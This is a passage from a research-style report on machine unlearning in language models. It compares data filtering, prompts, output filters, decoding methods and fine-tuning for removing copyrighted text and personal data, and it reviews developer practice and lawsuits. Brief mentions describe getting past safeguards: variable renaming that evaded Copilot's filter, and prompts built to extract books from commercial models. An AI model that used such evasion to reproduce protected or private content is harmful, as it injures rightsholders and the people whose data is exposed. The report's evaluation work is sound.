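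The Apertus team added a safeguard for text that gets through the filters. They used a version of the goldfish loss that left about 2% of the tokens out of the training loss, so that the model would not learn to predict every token of a passage. To test this, they inserted passages from public-domain books into the training data up to 128 times, and the method effectively prevented the model from reciting them. But near-duplicates could weaken this protection too. Liu and colleagues made up to 2,000 copies of a short text and replaced about half the tokens in each with random ones, at different positions. After fine-tuning on these copies, even a model with half a billion weights could recite the original.

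The goldfish loss also protects wording rather than facts, so a model trained with it could still learn where Anna Berg lives. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that removing names, addresses and identification numbers reduces leakage from fine-tuned models but doesn't necessarily end it. One reason may be that other details can still identify a person.

### Training only on openly licensed text

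Developers who collect only text they have permission to use don't have to search it for protected works. Kandpal and colleagues gathered 8 terabytes of such text from 30 sources, including old books, research papers, government documents and open-source code. They trained Comma, a model with 7 billion weights, on a trillion tokens of it. On more than half of the benchmarks, Comma beat models of the same size trained on the same amount of unlicensed text.

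It did especially well on academic knowledge and programming. It did worse on everyday common sense, probably because few personal blogs and hobby sites have open licences. A second version trained on two trillion tokens was competitive with Llama 2 7B, although the researchers had to repeat some sources up to 16 times. Both versions were well behind Qwen3 8B, which was trained on 36 trillion tokens. Openly licensed text is therefore enough to train a useful model, but its limited supply makes it hard to match the best models of the same size.

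The shortage is worse in other languages. *The German Commons* (Gienapp, 2025) describes the largest collection of openly licensed German text so far. It contains 154 billion tokens, about 1% of the amount used to train the language model Apertus.

Even a carefully licensed collection can contain protected text. People sometimes republish a work under a licence they had no right to grant, which Kandpal and colleagues call licence laundering. They left out several well-known datasets for this reason. They also warn that public-domain government documents may quote copyrighted books. These quotations are usually short, so Comma should be very unlikely to recite a whole modern novel. However, their benchmarks tested its abilities and did not measure how much protected text it had memorized.

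An open licence doesn't protect privacy either. The collection includes 40 million pages of court decisions, which often contain details about people's lives.

### Why filtering hasn't replaced fine-tuning

The main obstacle is that some requests arrive after a model's release. If Anna Berg complains then, filtering can only keep her address out of the next model. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the successor to the Swiss model, applies new robots.txt restrictions to older copies of the same pages. This keeps the newly blocked pages out of the new model, but the first Apertus was already trained on them. A developer can filter known content before training and use fine-tuning for requests that arrive later.

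The people who object may also have no control over the filter. A website's owner writes its robots.txt file, so a novelist can't use one to keep crawlers off a pirate site that hosts the book, and Anna Berg can't use one to keep them off a directory that lists her address. Developers could instead accept only sites known to allow copying, but they would lose far more data. For one collection of web images, *Apertus 1.5* estimates that such a rule would discard about 96% of the images, compared with 2% for a rule that discards only those with a known objection.

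Books are hard to separate from the rest of the web. To remove every trace of Harry Potter, a developer would have to find reviews, fan sites, news reports and school essays as well as the novels. The model would then know very little about one of the most famous characters in fiction. A rightsholder usually can't demand the removal of all this material, because copyright covers an author's expression rather than facts about the work. A suitable filter would remove long quotations and keep summaries, which is harder than matching a title.

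Classifiers also make mistakes. When Rathi and Radford deliberately added errors to their labels, even a small increase made filtering much less effective. Developers can compensate by lowering the threshold for removal, but then they lose more useful text. In DETER, mistakes do more harm because some wrongly flagged documents become targets for gradient ascent, which trains the model against their content instead of just leaving it out.

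Filtering also takes much more compute to study than fine-tuning, because researchers have to train a new model for each version of the data. O'Brien and colleagues trained each of their models on 550 billion tokens.

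## Can prompts and output filters do the job without changing the weights?

If people can use a model only through its developer's servers, the developer can often keep private addresses or copyrighted passages out of the answers without retraining the model. The developer can add text to the prompt, check the finished answer, or change how the model chooses its next token. Qiu and colleagues call this inference-time unlearning because it happens while the model is answering. It is quick to set up and easy to undo, but the content stays in the weights.

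### Instructions and examples

The simplest method is to put an instruction before every question. Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024), in *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, told several models to answer as if they had never known about the Harry Potter books. This halved Llama 2 7B's familiarity score, the measure Eldan and Russinovich had used, but 20 steps of fine-tuning lowered it further. Larger models followed the instruction better, and GPT-4 scored lower than the fine-tuned Llama model. The instruction also cut the 7B model's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, from 58% to 19%. On TOFU, a one-line instruction to forget certain authors didn't change the answers at all.

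In-context unlearning adds examples to the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. *In-Context Unlearning* (Pawelczyk, Neel and Lakkaraju, 2023) tested it mainly on models fine-tuned to classify short texts. Suppose a model learned from a record that lists Alice's net worth and postcode and labels her "positive". To remove the record's influence, the developer begins each prompt with the same record and a different label, such as "neutral". The developer then adds two to six other records with their correct labels, followed by the user's question. The wrong label lowers the model's confidence in its original label for Alice, and the correct examples keep it from overcorrecting.

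This prompting method hid the deleted records from an attacker better than gradient ascent did in 14 of 16 comparisons. But when the model had to forget 10 items in a question-answering task, its accuracy fell from 72% to 60%. The prompt also gets longer with every deletion request, and the tests covered at most 20 deletions at once. *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* (2024) objects that these tests mostly measure classification rather than knowledge, and that giving wrong answers isn't forgetting.

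The method is awkward for private data because the prompt has to contain the record being removed. It worked much less well when Pawelczyk and colleagues used a random record with a wrong label instead. To remove a record about Anna Berg, the developer would have to put it into every user's prompt, and attackers can sometimes extract a prompt.

### Trained soft prompts

A language model turns each token of a prompt into a list of numbers before processing it. A soft prompt is a set of these lists that don't correspond to any words. The developer finds them by gradient descent, without changing the model's weights, then puts them in front of every question.

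In *Soft Prompting for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Bhaila, Van and Wu (2024) used 30 of these lists with Llama 2 7B, which by their count meant adjusting 1.19 million numbers instead of 6.74 billion. Their loss, which resembles a fine-tuning objective, pushes the model towards an uninformative answer such as "unknown" on the forget set and the right answers on the retain set, with a KL penalty to keep other predictions stable.

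In one test, the model had to forget film reviews that mentioned particular people. Its accuracy at classifying these reviews as positive or negative fell from 99.7% to 13.0%, while its accuracy on the other reviews stayed above 99%. But before unlearning, the model had also correctly classified 96% of unseen reviews about the same people. A model retrained without the forgotten reviews would probably classify most of them correctly too, so 13% is much lower than it should be.

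Soft prompts save memory but not much time. One pass over the data took about as long as it did with gradient difference, because training still requires computing the gradient through the whole model. For the same reason, only someone with access to the weights can train a soft prompt.

### Checking the finished answer

An output filter is a separate program that checks an answer before the user receives it. The simplest kind looks for matching text. Suppose a novel contains this sentence:

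"Every night the old captain locked the harbour gate and counted the boats twice."

If the filter stores every run of ten consecutive words, this 14-word sentence gives it five runs. All five include "gate", so a copy that says "door" instead contains none of them and passes. A filter that stores five-word runs would catch that copy, because half of its ten runs don't include "gate". But it would still pass this version:

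"Every night the elderly captain locked the harbour door and counted the boats again."

Eleven of the 14 words are the same, but no more than four in a row match. The developer could store even shorter runs, but the filter would then block many ordinary phrases.

Other filters judge what an answer is about. Thaker and colleagues tried four on TOFU. One searched for the names of the forgotten authors, two asked a language model whether the answer contained information about them, and one was a small classifier trained on TOFU data. These are the results when the model had to forget 10% of the authors:

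| Filter | Forgotten questions blocked | Retained questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Name search | 92% | 100% |
| GPT-4 | 92% | 99.5% |
| Trained classifier | 97% | 93% |
| Llama 2 7B | 92.5% | 21% |

The name search worked so well because nearly every TOFU question concerns exactly one named author. Real requests are messier. A filter that blocks the name Anna Berg would also block harmless news about her or anyone else with that name, but it would let through "She lives at 12 Mill Road."

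An output filter is also useless when the answer reveals nothing about the topic, such as a single letter on a multiple-choice test. For the hazardous biology questions in WMDP, Thaker and colleagues filtered the questions instead, which lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points, half as much as RMU did. *ICCU* (2026) also filters questions, and points out that the filter has to cover every removal request made so far.

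### Preventing copies token by token

A developer can also intervene while the model is generating text. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) introduced MemFree, which checks, before the model adds each token, whether that token would complete a run of ten tokens from the training data. If it would, the model has to choose another. The runs are stored in a Bloom filter, a compact table that never misses a stored run but occasionally flags one that isn't there. For 800 gigabytes of training text, a filter containing the frequently repeated runs took up 1.6 gigabytes.

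MemFree prevents exact copies longer than nine tokens, provided the table contains the relevant runs. But the models often produced near-copies instead, with a spelling mistake, different spacing or "&" for "and". In the worst cases, the output differed from the original in only about one token in ten. Users can also cause such changes. The researchers got past the filter in GitHub's coding assistant Copilot by giving variables French names.

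*Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared MemFree with other methods on a Llama 2 7B chat model that had memorized news articles. The first column shows how often the model copied less under each method than under another method picked at random. The second column shows the model's score on questions about facts in the articles. Copyright doesn't cover those facts.

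| Method | Copied less | Facts from the articles | MMLU | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 40.5 | 35.3 | 1.00 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 54% | 33.4 | 34.0 | 1.00 |
| MemFree | 25% | 36.2 | 35.3 | 0.94 |
| R-CAD | 42% | 40.5 | 35.3 | 0.53 |
| Gradient ascent | 30% | 26.9 | 27.9 | 1.00 |
| Gradient difference | 64% | 16.9 | 15.8 | 1.00 |
| Preference training | 66% | 28.3 | 33.1 | 1.00 |

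R-CAD looks up the protected article and lowers the scores of tokens that the article makes more likely. Its factual score is misleadingly good, because it dropped to 5.7 when the lookup always found the right article. Two of the three fine-tuning methods prevented copying best, but all three lost at least 30% of the factual score. That loss is unnecessary if the rightsholder objects only to copying. Instructions and MemFree can also limit copying from web pages that a model retrieves while answering, which unlearning can't do because that text was never in the weights.

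A newer method doesn't need a list of protected works. He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, ran Llama 3.1 70B alongside TinyComma, a model with 1.8 billion weights trained only on openly licensed text. At each token, they combined the two predictions:

combined probability ∝ (TinyComma's probability)ʷ × (Llama's probability)¹⁻ʷ

The weight w is the smallest that keeps the KL divergence from TinyComma within a budget. Suppose only two words could come next, and Llama gives "gate" a probability of 0.9 while TinyComma gives it 0.1. With w = 0.5, both words end up at 0.5, which uses 0.51 of the budget. Tokens on which the models agree use almost none, and the unused budget carries over to later tokens. Because copying tends to begin early, the method starts with a smaller budget if the prompt looks like memorized text.

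The researchers tested this on 16 copyrighted novels, with settings that removed at least three quarters of the difference in copying between the two models. The combined model wrote fluently and was only about 1.1 times slower than Llama alone. In biographies, 53% of its factual claims were correct, compared with 9% for TinyComma. The method is designed to preserve facts, which is good for copyright but not for privacy, and a short address may fit within the budget.

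Telling the models not to copy barely helped in these tests, although it had worked fairly well for Wei and colleagues. The results probably differ because He and colleagues used base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions.

In *SCOPE*, Zhang, Hu and Wan (2025) tried to keep a model from paraphrasing copyrighted text by limiting the internal activations associated with that text during generation. They report less copying and no loss of general ability.

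### Blocking an answer or imitating a retrained model

Thaker and colleagues concluded that such simple guardrails can perform comparably to fine-tuning. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, reached a very different conclusion about prompts. They applied six methods to the same Llama 3.2 3B model, which had learned all the TOFU authors. The first three columns show forget quality.

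| Method | 1% forgotten | 5% forgotten | 10% forgotten | Model utility at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.49 |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.53 |
| AltPO | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| RMU | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Soft prompts | 0.27 | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.23 |
| In-context unlearning | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.006 | 0.45 |

The two studies' results conflict less than they seem to. Thaker and colleagues succeeded on TOFU with filters, which Gupta and colleagues didn't test. When Thaker's group tried a prompt on TOFU, it failed.

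The rest of the disagreement comes from the choice of metric. Thaker and colleagues counted how often the system refused to answer questions about forgotten authors. A perfect filter scores 100%, while a retrained model would score close to zero because it usually invents an answer. Forget quality instead measures how closely the system resembles the retrained model, and Thaker and colleagues acknowledge that their filters "would not pass such a test". With the name search, the test often can't be calculated, because the truth ratio divides by the probability of the paraphrased right answer. Most of these answers contain the author's name, so the filter reduces their probability to zero.

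They argue that this matters little in practice because an ordinary user has no retrained model to compare with. That is reasonable if the aim is to keep Anna Berg's address from strangers. But a refusal that appears only when someone asks about her reveals that the developer has blocked something.

Gupta and colleagues also conclude that prompt-based methods get worse as the forget set grows. Their numbers don't really support this, because the test behind forget quality becomes stricter with more questions. The p-values imply that the largest gap between the soft-prompt model's curve and the retrained model's shrank from about 0.22 on the 1% split to 0.14 on the 10% split, and from 0.20 to 0.12 for in-context unlearning. Fine-tuning with NPO, SimNPO or AltPO still came much closer to the retrained model, with a gap of at most 0.04 on the 10% split. Soft prompts also had less than half the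 utility of the fine-tuning methods, which the strictness of the test can't explain. A high forget quality doesn't prove deletion, though, since adversarial prompts recovered many of the facts from the fine-tuned models.

A model can imitate a retrained one without any change to its weights. *Divergence Decoding* (2026) adjusts the predictions of a model with 8 billion weights using two models with 1 billion weights each, one fine-tuned on all the TOFU authors and the other only on those to be retained. The adjusted model scored 0.78 on a combined measure of forgetting, privacy and utility, the same as the retrained model. Training the second small model is easy on TOFU, but for content learned in pretraining, it could mean pretraining a small model again for each batch of requests.

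### Hosted models and downloaded ones

Prompts and output filters suit a model that stays on the developer's servers. A developer can add Anna Berg's address to a filter the day she complains, and remove it if the request turns out to be a mistake. Thaker and colleagues suggest using prompts as a temporary measure until the developer can fine-tune the model, and Pawelczyk and colleagues see in-context unlearning as a similar stopgap.

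None of this protects a model that people can download, because anyone who runs it on their own computer can leave these devices off.

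## Does fine-tuning delete the content or hide it?

Fine-tuning mostly hides content instead of deleting it. Researchers can usually still find traces of the content inside the model, and brief further training often restores it. Newer methods make the content harder to recover, but one that nearly matched retraining in small tests needed more than half as much computation.

### What each possibility predicts

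If fine-tuning deletes Anna Berg's address, the model is like one that never saw it. Relearning the address should take as long as learning it the first time, and the model's activations should not reveal it. If fine-tuning only suppresses the address, the weights still hold it, and a small change to them may bring it back.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a strict definition of deletion, under which the weights after unlearning must not depend on what the right answer was. Suppose Anna Berg is equally likely to live at number 12 or number 14. If the information is gone, someone who studies the unlearned weights can guess her house number correctly only half the time. In information theory terms, the weights and the answer then share zero bits of information, compared with one bit if the weights always reveal the answer.

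Nobody can directly measure whether fine-tuning has deleted content from a large model or hidden it, so researchers look for signs that the content is still there. Finding none doesn't prove the content was deleted, because another test might find some.

### Brief further training

A model can behave as if it had never learned something and still hold it in its weights. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small model on English and Korean and another only on English. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions in both languages, until the two models' predictions were almost the same. But when they trained both models on Korean text for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. They got the same result with arithmetic, using multiplication and division as the skills to forget.

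Deeb and Roger tested facts that Llama 3 8B had learned in pretraining. Training a model on forgotten facts might simply teach them again, so they chose facts that don't help anyone guess the others, such as the years of twentieth-century events. After making the model unlearn all of them, they trained it on four fifths and tested it on the rest. They calculated

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model ÷ accuracy of the original model

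with both accuracies measured after the same extra training. The rate was at least 88% for gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, counting only models that had lost at most 5% of their accuracy on other questions. Perfect deletion wouldn't bring the rate to zero, because the questions were multiple-choice. If the original model scores 80% and guessing gives 25%, the rate would still be 31%. But 88% is far above that, and since the extra training didn't include the tested facts, the model can only have got them from its own weights.

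Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) report a similar recovery in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, but it is weaker evidence. They trained Yi-6B to forget a set of research abstracts and computer code, on which its accuracy had been 78.9%. One more pass of training on the same set brought accuracy back to about 77% for two of the methods, gradient ascent with a KL penalty and training on random labels. However, the random labels had lowered accuracy by less than five points, and the extra pass may have taught the model some of the content again.

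Xu and colleagues' tests with repeated removal requests are more informative. After a series of removals, some models did badly on everything, including what they were supposed to keep, and then recovered fully after brief training. A model may therefore still hold the content even when it performs badly across the board. They found only one case in which a model seemed to lose the targeted material permanently without wider damage.

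The extra training doesn't have to involve the forgotten material. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that unlearned models tend to recover that material after fine-tuning on harmless data, which ideally wouldn't happen with a retrained model. A company that downloads an unlearned model and fine-tunes it for its own use could accidentally bring back Anna Berg's address.

### Lower numerical precision

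Developers often round a model's weights to save memory, which is called quantization. With evenly spaced values, the gap between them is

step = (largest weight − smallest weight) ÷ 2^bits

If the weights lie between −1 and 1, the rounding step is 0.125 at 4 bits and about 0.008 at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.5 to 0.505. At 4 bits, both values round to 0.5 and the change disappears, but at 8 bits the new value rounds to 0.508 and the change survives. *QUAIL* (2026) explains that if rounding erases the change in enough weights, the rounded model is practically the same as a rounded copy of the original. Small training steps and retain terms protect a model by limiting how far its weights move, so they probably also make unlearning easier to undo by rounding.

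Rounding doesn't always restore the content, though. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work in which rounding partly restored forgotten knowledge, but they found hardly any such effect for private details in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*. They scored a model's answers from 0 (exactly right) to 1 (completely wrong). With four fine-tuning methods, rounding to 4 bits changed the scores for birth years and social insurance numbers by at most 0.03.

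Hu and colleagues think private details behave differently from general knowledge. The result may also be due to their training settings, since they made between 20 and 120 passes over these forget sets, which could have moved the weights too far for rounding to undo.

### Traces inside the model

Hu and colleagues recovered much more with full access to the models' weights. They had trained DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B on the birth years, blood types, postcodes and social insurance numbers of 400 invented people. They then used five fine-tuning methods to remove one kind of detail about 5 or 20 of those people.

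After gradient ascent with a KL penalty, DeepSeek answered questions about the forgotten postcodes with nonsense and got the maximum error score. In an audit, researchers still recovered up to 97% of the postcode information. The forget set covered only five people and the score counts matching characters, so 97% probably means nearly every character of five postcodes. Refusal training did no better at deleting birth years, with an error score of 0.82 when the model answered normally and 0.03 under the audit. The same audit recovered nothing beyond chance from a retrained model.

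NPO performed best. Its error score for birth years was 0.55, close to the average of about 0.49 for a random guess among the 31 possible years. Hu and colleagues interpret the score as incomplete forgetting, but the model may have forgotten the years about as well as it should. For postcodes, however, a broader search of the NPO model still came closer to the right answers than random guessing.

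Rewording questions can also recover content. In tests by Gupta and colleagues, fine-tuned models with high forget quality leaked content in 73% to 84% of responses to adversarial questions, compared with 87.5% for the untreated model.

In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of the content in the activations without trying to recover any answers. They gave a model a question about Harry Potter and the same question with the name replaced, then subtracted one set of activations from the other. The result should mostly reflect the information the model holds about the name. The differences from many such questions should point in similar directions if the model holds information about the subject, and scatter if it doesn't.

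To measure the scatter, Peleg and colleagues scaled averages of these differences to length 1 and took the squared distance between each pair. For example, the squared distance is 0.4 between (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), which point in similar directions, and 2 between (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles. Across ten models, the average squared distance was 1.2 higher for TOFU's invented authors than for Harry Potter.

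They then applied five unlearning methods to three models. After gradient ascent, Llama 3 8B reproduced none of the forgotten text by the usual measure of overlapping words, but the scatter was almost the same as before. RMU, which changes activations directly, increased the scatter more but didn't erase the pattern.

This evidence is indirect because Peleg and colleagues had no retrained model as an example of real deletion. The scatter also did not consistently predict how easily content could be recovered. More scatter went with less recovery under one kind of attack and more recovery under two others, with correlations of only about 0.5 in either direction.

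*SoK* describes another sign of suppression. Before unlearning, a model had similar activations for TOFU authors it was supposed to forget, authors it was supposed to keep, and authors it had never seen. After gradient ascent, only the first group's activations were distinct, although a model that had really forgotten those authors should treat them like unseen ones. Putting a question about one of those authors next to an ordinary question also made the model fail the ordinary one. The model seems to have learned to detect the material it was supposed to forget and respond as if it had no knowledge.

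Tests of this kind can miss knowledge that a model still has, or wrongly suggest that knowledge remains. Deeb and Roger point out that simple classifiers find little in the activations of RMU models, even though other attacks recover the knowledge. According to *SoK*, some attacks are so powerful that they can make a model produce text it was never trained on. Auditors can detect these false alarms by running the same test on a retrained model, as Hu and colleagues did.

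### Can anyone tell that the text was used?

A removal can also fail by revealing that a text was in the training data. If a model had been trained on the records of patients with a particular disease, for example, showing that someone's record was included would reveal their diagnosis. Auditors check for this with membership inference attacks, which also produced the privacy scores at SemEval.

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) made this one of six criteria for judging unlearning. The data owner wants the model not to reproduce the text, answer questions about it, or reveal that it was used. The developer wants the model to keep its other knowledge and the method to work for large forget sets and repeated requests.

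For the third criterion, they measured how well an attack could distinguish the forgotten text from similar text the model had never seen:

privacy leakage = (AUC of the unlearned model − AUC of the retrained model) ÷ AUC of the retrained model

Negative leakage means the loss on the forgotten text is still suspiciously low, and positive leakage means it is suspiciously high. On the news task, the retrained model's AUC was 0.47, so a leakage of 108% means an AUC of about 0.98 and a leakage of −96% means an AUC of about 0.02. The attack works almost perfectly in either case.

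MUSE tested eight methods on BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels. For the novels, the retain set was a fan encyclopedia, because a model can legitimately know facts about the series. The table adds leakage scores to the news results already given and shows all four scores for the novels.

| Method | News: leakage | Novels: verbatim recall | Novels: knowledge | Novels: leakage | Encyclopedia: knowledge kept |
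|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | −99.8% | 99.8 | 59.4 | −57.5% | 66.9 |
| Retrained model | 0% | 14.3 | 28.9 | 0% | 74.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 5.2% | 0.0 | 0.0 | −25.0% | 0.0 |
| Gradient difference | 108.1% | 0.0 | 0.0 | −26.5% | 10.7 |
| Ascent with KL penalty | −96.1% | 16.0 | 21.9 | −40.2% | 37.2 |
| NPO with retain loss | 105.8% | 0.0 | 0.0 | −30.8% | 22.8 |
| NPO with KL penalty | −95.8% | 17.0 | 25.0 | −43.5% | 44.6 |

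With a KL penalty, gradient ascent and NPO came close to the retrained model on recall and knowledge of the novels. But the attack still detected that the novels had been in the training data, and the models lost much of their knowledge from the encyclopedia. On the news task, only plain gradient ascent had a leakage score near zero, and it left the model unable to answer anything.

The models kept less of their other knowledge as the forget set grew, and tended to lose more with each successive removal request. Lee, Huang and colleagues tested this by enlarging the news forget set from 0.8 million to 3.3 million tokens and, separately, by removing the larger set in four successive requests.

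Passing a membership test still wouldn't prove that the content was deleted. As Deeb and Roger note, these tests estimate whether a particular text was in the training data, not whether the model contains a particular fact. A model could pass the test for one web page about Anna Berg and still contain her address from another.

### Why benchmarks overstate forgetting

TOFU and MUSE only test whether a model can forget what it learned in fine-tuning. Most real requests concern knowledge from pretraining, which seems harder to remove. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) compared the two kinds of knowledge in models that process images as well as text. Averaged over eight unlearning methods, the models forgot pretrained knowledge more slowly than fine-tuned knowledge.

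The paper also gives a theoretical reason. If a model learned something in fine-tuning, the weights from before that fine-tuning already meet the target for forgetting, and using them means losing no other knowledge. No such earlier version exists for something learned in pretraining. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions about how the model's scores change with its weights, forgetting it must mean losing some other knowledge.

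Deeb and Roger reach a similar conclusion about durability. They also tested invented birthdays that they had taught the model by fine-tuning, and they warn that benchmarks built this way may overestimate how well unlearning resists recovery. Part of the forgetting in such benchmarks may not come from the unlearning method because, as *SoK* points out, models easily lose recently fine-tuned material during any further training.

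The way evaluators collect answers can also hide knowledge. Many tests record only the answer a model gives when it always picks the most probable token. If "Lane" has a probability of 0.4 and "Road", the correct word, has 0.35, the model passes such a test on Anna Berg's address. But if it picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, as chatbots often do, it will say "Road" about a third of the time.

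Benchmarks also provide unusually convenient retain sets. TOFU's retain set contains the same kind of author biographies as its forget set, and this similarity tends to limit the damage to the model. A developer who can't predict the next removal request will rarely have a retain set that matches it so well.

### When hiding may be enough

*SoK* argues that suppression can be enough in practice if a model no longer produces the content under expected conditions of use. This argument is strongest for verbatim copying, because an author who objects to long extracts may not care whether the weights still encode them, as long as nobody receives them. The MUSE results partly support this: NPO with a KL penalty reduced the score for reciting the Harry Potter novels from 99.8 to 17.0, close to the retrained model's 14.3.

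But MUSE used ordinary prompts and did not change the model's weights after unlearning. The argument is therefore more convincing for a model on the developer's own servers than for one that people can download and train further. It is also weaker for private facts, since one successful attempt is enough to reveal an address.

### Sturdier training objectives

Some newer methods do much better on particular tests. *KUDA* found no consistent recovery when it rounded the weights of its unlearned models to 8 or 4 bits, although 4-bit rounding made the models somewhat worse in general. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) had mixed results on MUSE. Rounding to 4 bits raised its model's score for knowledge of the forgotten news articles from 19.4 to 28.8, so some of that knowledge came back, but the score for the novels fell from 30.9 to 25.5.

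Resisting further training is harder. On TOFU, the method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) slowed the recovery of forgotten answers more than gradient ascent, NPO or refusals did, but less than retraining did. Lee, Foote and colleagues also tested two older methods designed to resist further training. One looks for weights at which small changes hardly affect the model's behaviour, and the other adds noise to the activations for unwanted text. Both got significantly worse at blocking the forgotten skills when the researchers trained the models for longer, so a short test can make a method look more durable than it is.

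### Distilling into a fresh model

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to copy the predictions of another, the teacher. Lee, Foote and colleagues used an unlearned model as the teacher and started the student from random weights. The student learned to match the teacher's outputs, but didn't inherit the weights that still encoded the suppressed skill. It relearned Korean or multiplication much more slowly than the teacher did, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

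Training a student from scratch is expensive, so they also tried starting from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

new weight = (1 − α) × unlearned weight + α × β × random noise

The number α sets how much of the old model to destroy, and β sets the strength of the noise. Suppose a weight is 0.5 and the noise is 0.3. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the new weight is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.3, or about 0.22. Distillation then repairs the damage. A larger α makes the removal more durable but takes more computation.

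At its strongest setting, this method removed content as durably as retraining on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computation. For a model like Olmo 3, each removal would cost about $1.7 million to $2.2 million, compared with $2.75 million for retraining. The method saves much more on labelling, because it required labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. Many developers already distil large models into smaller ones, and for them unlearning first would add little to the cost.

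Lee, Foote and colleagues got weaker results on a more realistic task, removing hazardous knowledge from Gemma 2 2B. Their method made the knowledge harder to relearn, but the model's MMLU score fell by 4.88%. Other methods offered a similar balance between resistance to relearning and general ability. The researchers suspect they distilled too briefly, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining.

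All these experiments removed broad skills or fields of knowledge, so it is unclear how well distillation would remove a single address. The student copies the teacher's predictions, so if the teacher still made "Road" slightly too likely after "Anna Berg lives at 12 Mill", the student could learn to do the same.

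## What do developers, courts and regulators rely on?

Developers of widely used models mostly describe filtering their training data, training models to refuse, and blocking outputs. None seems to have documented a deployed model that has unlearned a particular book or a particular person's data. Whether fine-tuning would satisfy the law depends on the rule, because some rules concern what the weights contain and others concern what users can get out of the model.

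### What developers say they do

For personal data, developers mainly describe filtering. In the system card for GPT-5, a 2025 safety report, OpenAI states that it filters training data to reduce personal information. Google describes similar filters in its 2025 model card for Gemma 3.

For copyrighted text, much of the evidence comes from lawsuits. In *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), brought by a group of authors, the judge described how Meta had trained its Llama models further to stop them from reciting protected text. Even prompts designed to extract the plaintiffs' books produced no more than about 50 words from any of them. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues extracted a *Harry Potter* novel from Llama 3.1 70B, but it was not one of the plaintiffs' books.

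Meta's training was a form of fine-tuning, so developers do use fine-tuning in real products. But Meta apparently intended it to stop the models from reciting text, which is a more modest aim than making them behave as if they had never seen a certain book.

Anthropic has relied on filters. The judge in *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025) noted that the company had put software between its model and its users to block infringing text. The same year, Anthropic agreed with music publishers to keep its safeguards against reproducing lyrics and apply them to new models.

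Such safeguards can also help a company in court. In October 2026, Anthropic asked a judge to dismiss part of a lawsuit by the music publisher BMG. According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks the court to dismiss BMG's lyrics-output claim* (2026), Anthropic argued that all six of BMG's examples came from a 2023 declaration, and that BMG itself had said later models had stronger guardrails.

Blocking is less precise for personal data. In 2024, the privacy organization noyb filed a complaint about ChatGPT giving the wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not block the date without blocking everything else about the person.

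These safeguards also have gaps. Researchers extracted long parts of books from four commercial systems. They needed prompts designed to get around safeguards for GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but not for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Grok 3 (Lemley and Cooper, *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, 2026).

Developers may use unlearning without saying so, since they publish few details about how they train their models. Some AI companies tell musicians that they can take songs out later. In *Can AI Unlearn Music?*, Houghton (2026) reports a warning from Chris Castle of the website MusicTechPolicy that a promise to leave songs out of future training doesn't prove an existing model no longer retains them.

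### Two aims with the same name

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) argues that people use "unlearning" for two different aims. One is to remove the effect of certain training data from a model's weights, and the other is to stop certain content from appearing in its outputs. A developer can achieve either aim without the other.

A model can still produce content that its developer has removed from the training data. For example, if a developer deletes a phone number and retrains, the new model could still generate that number from what it has learned about phone numbers in general. The image generator CommonCanvas learned only from images with Creative Commons licences, but it can still draw a recognizable Mickey Mouse because those images included people's personal photographs of the character.

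Removing data also doesn't stop a model from inferring the same information. If a developer retrains a model without one patient's records, and a user then gives it the patient's address and age, the model might still infer the patient's illness from what it learned about similar people.

Bogen and colleagues count retraining as removal, along with methods such as SISA that give the same guarantee. They classify most unlearning methods for generative models, including further training and model editing, as suppression, and compare them to the training that makes chatbots behave well. On this view, fine-tuning has the same aim as an output filter. This view is consistent with evidence that fine-tuned models still contain much of the content that fine-tuning was supposed to remove.

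The distinction matters because people object for different reasons. If Anna Berg never agreed to the use of her data, keeping her address out of the outputs doesn't resolve her complaint. If she only wants to keep strangers from finding her house, removing one web page from the training data may not help, but a filter might. The two aims can conflict, because the developer may have to keep her address to filter it out.

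Another reason copyright compliance is hard to automate is that copyright can cover outputs that are "substantially similar" to a work, and no formula can decide substantial similarity for all kinds of works. A method that suppresses one picture of Mickey Mouse may miss another, and suppressing every picture of him would also block lawful parodies.

### When does a model contain a copy?

Lemley and Cooper count more than 100 pending lawsuits over generative AI and copyright. Most are about training or outputs, and by mid-2026 no US court had decided whether a model's weights can be a copy of a book.

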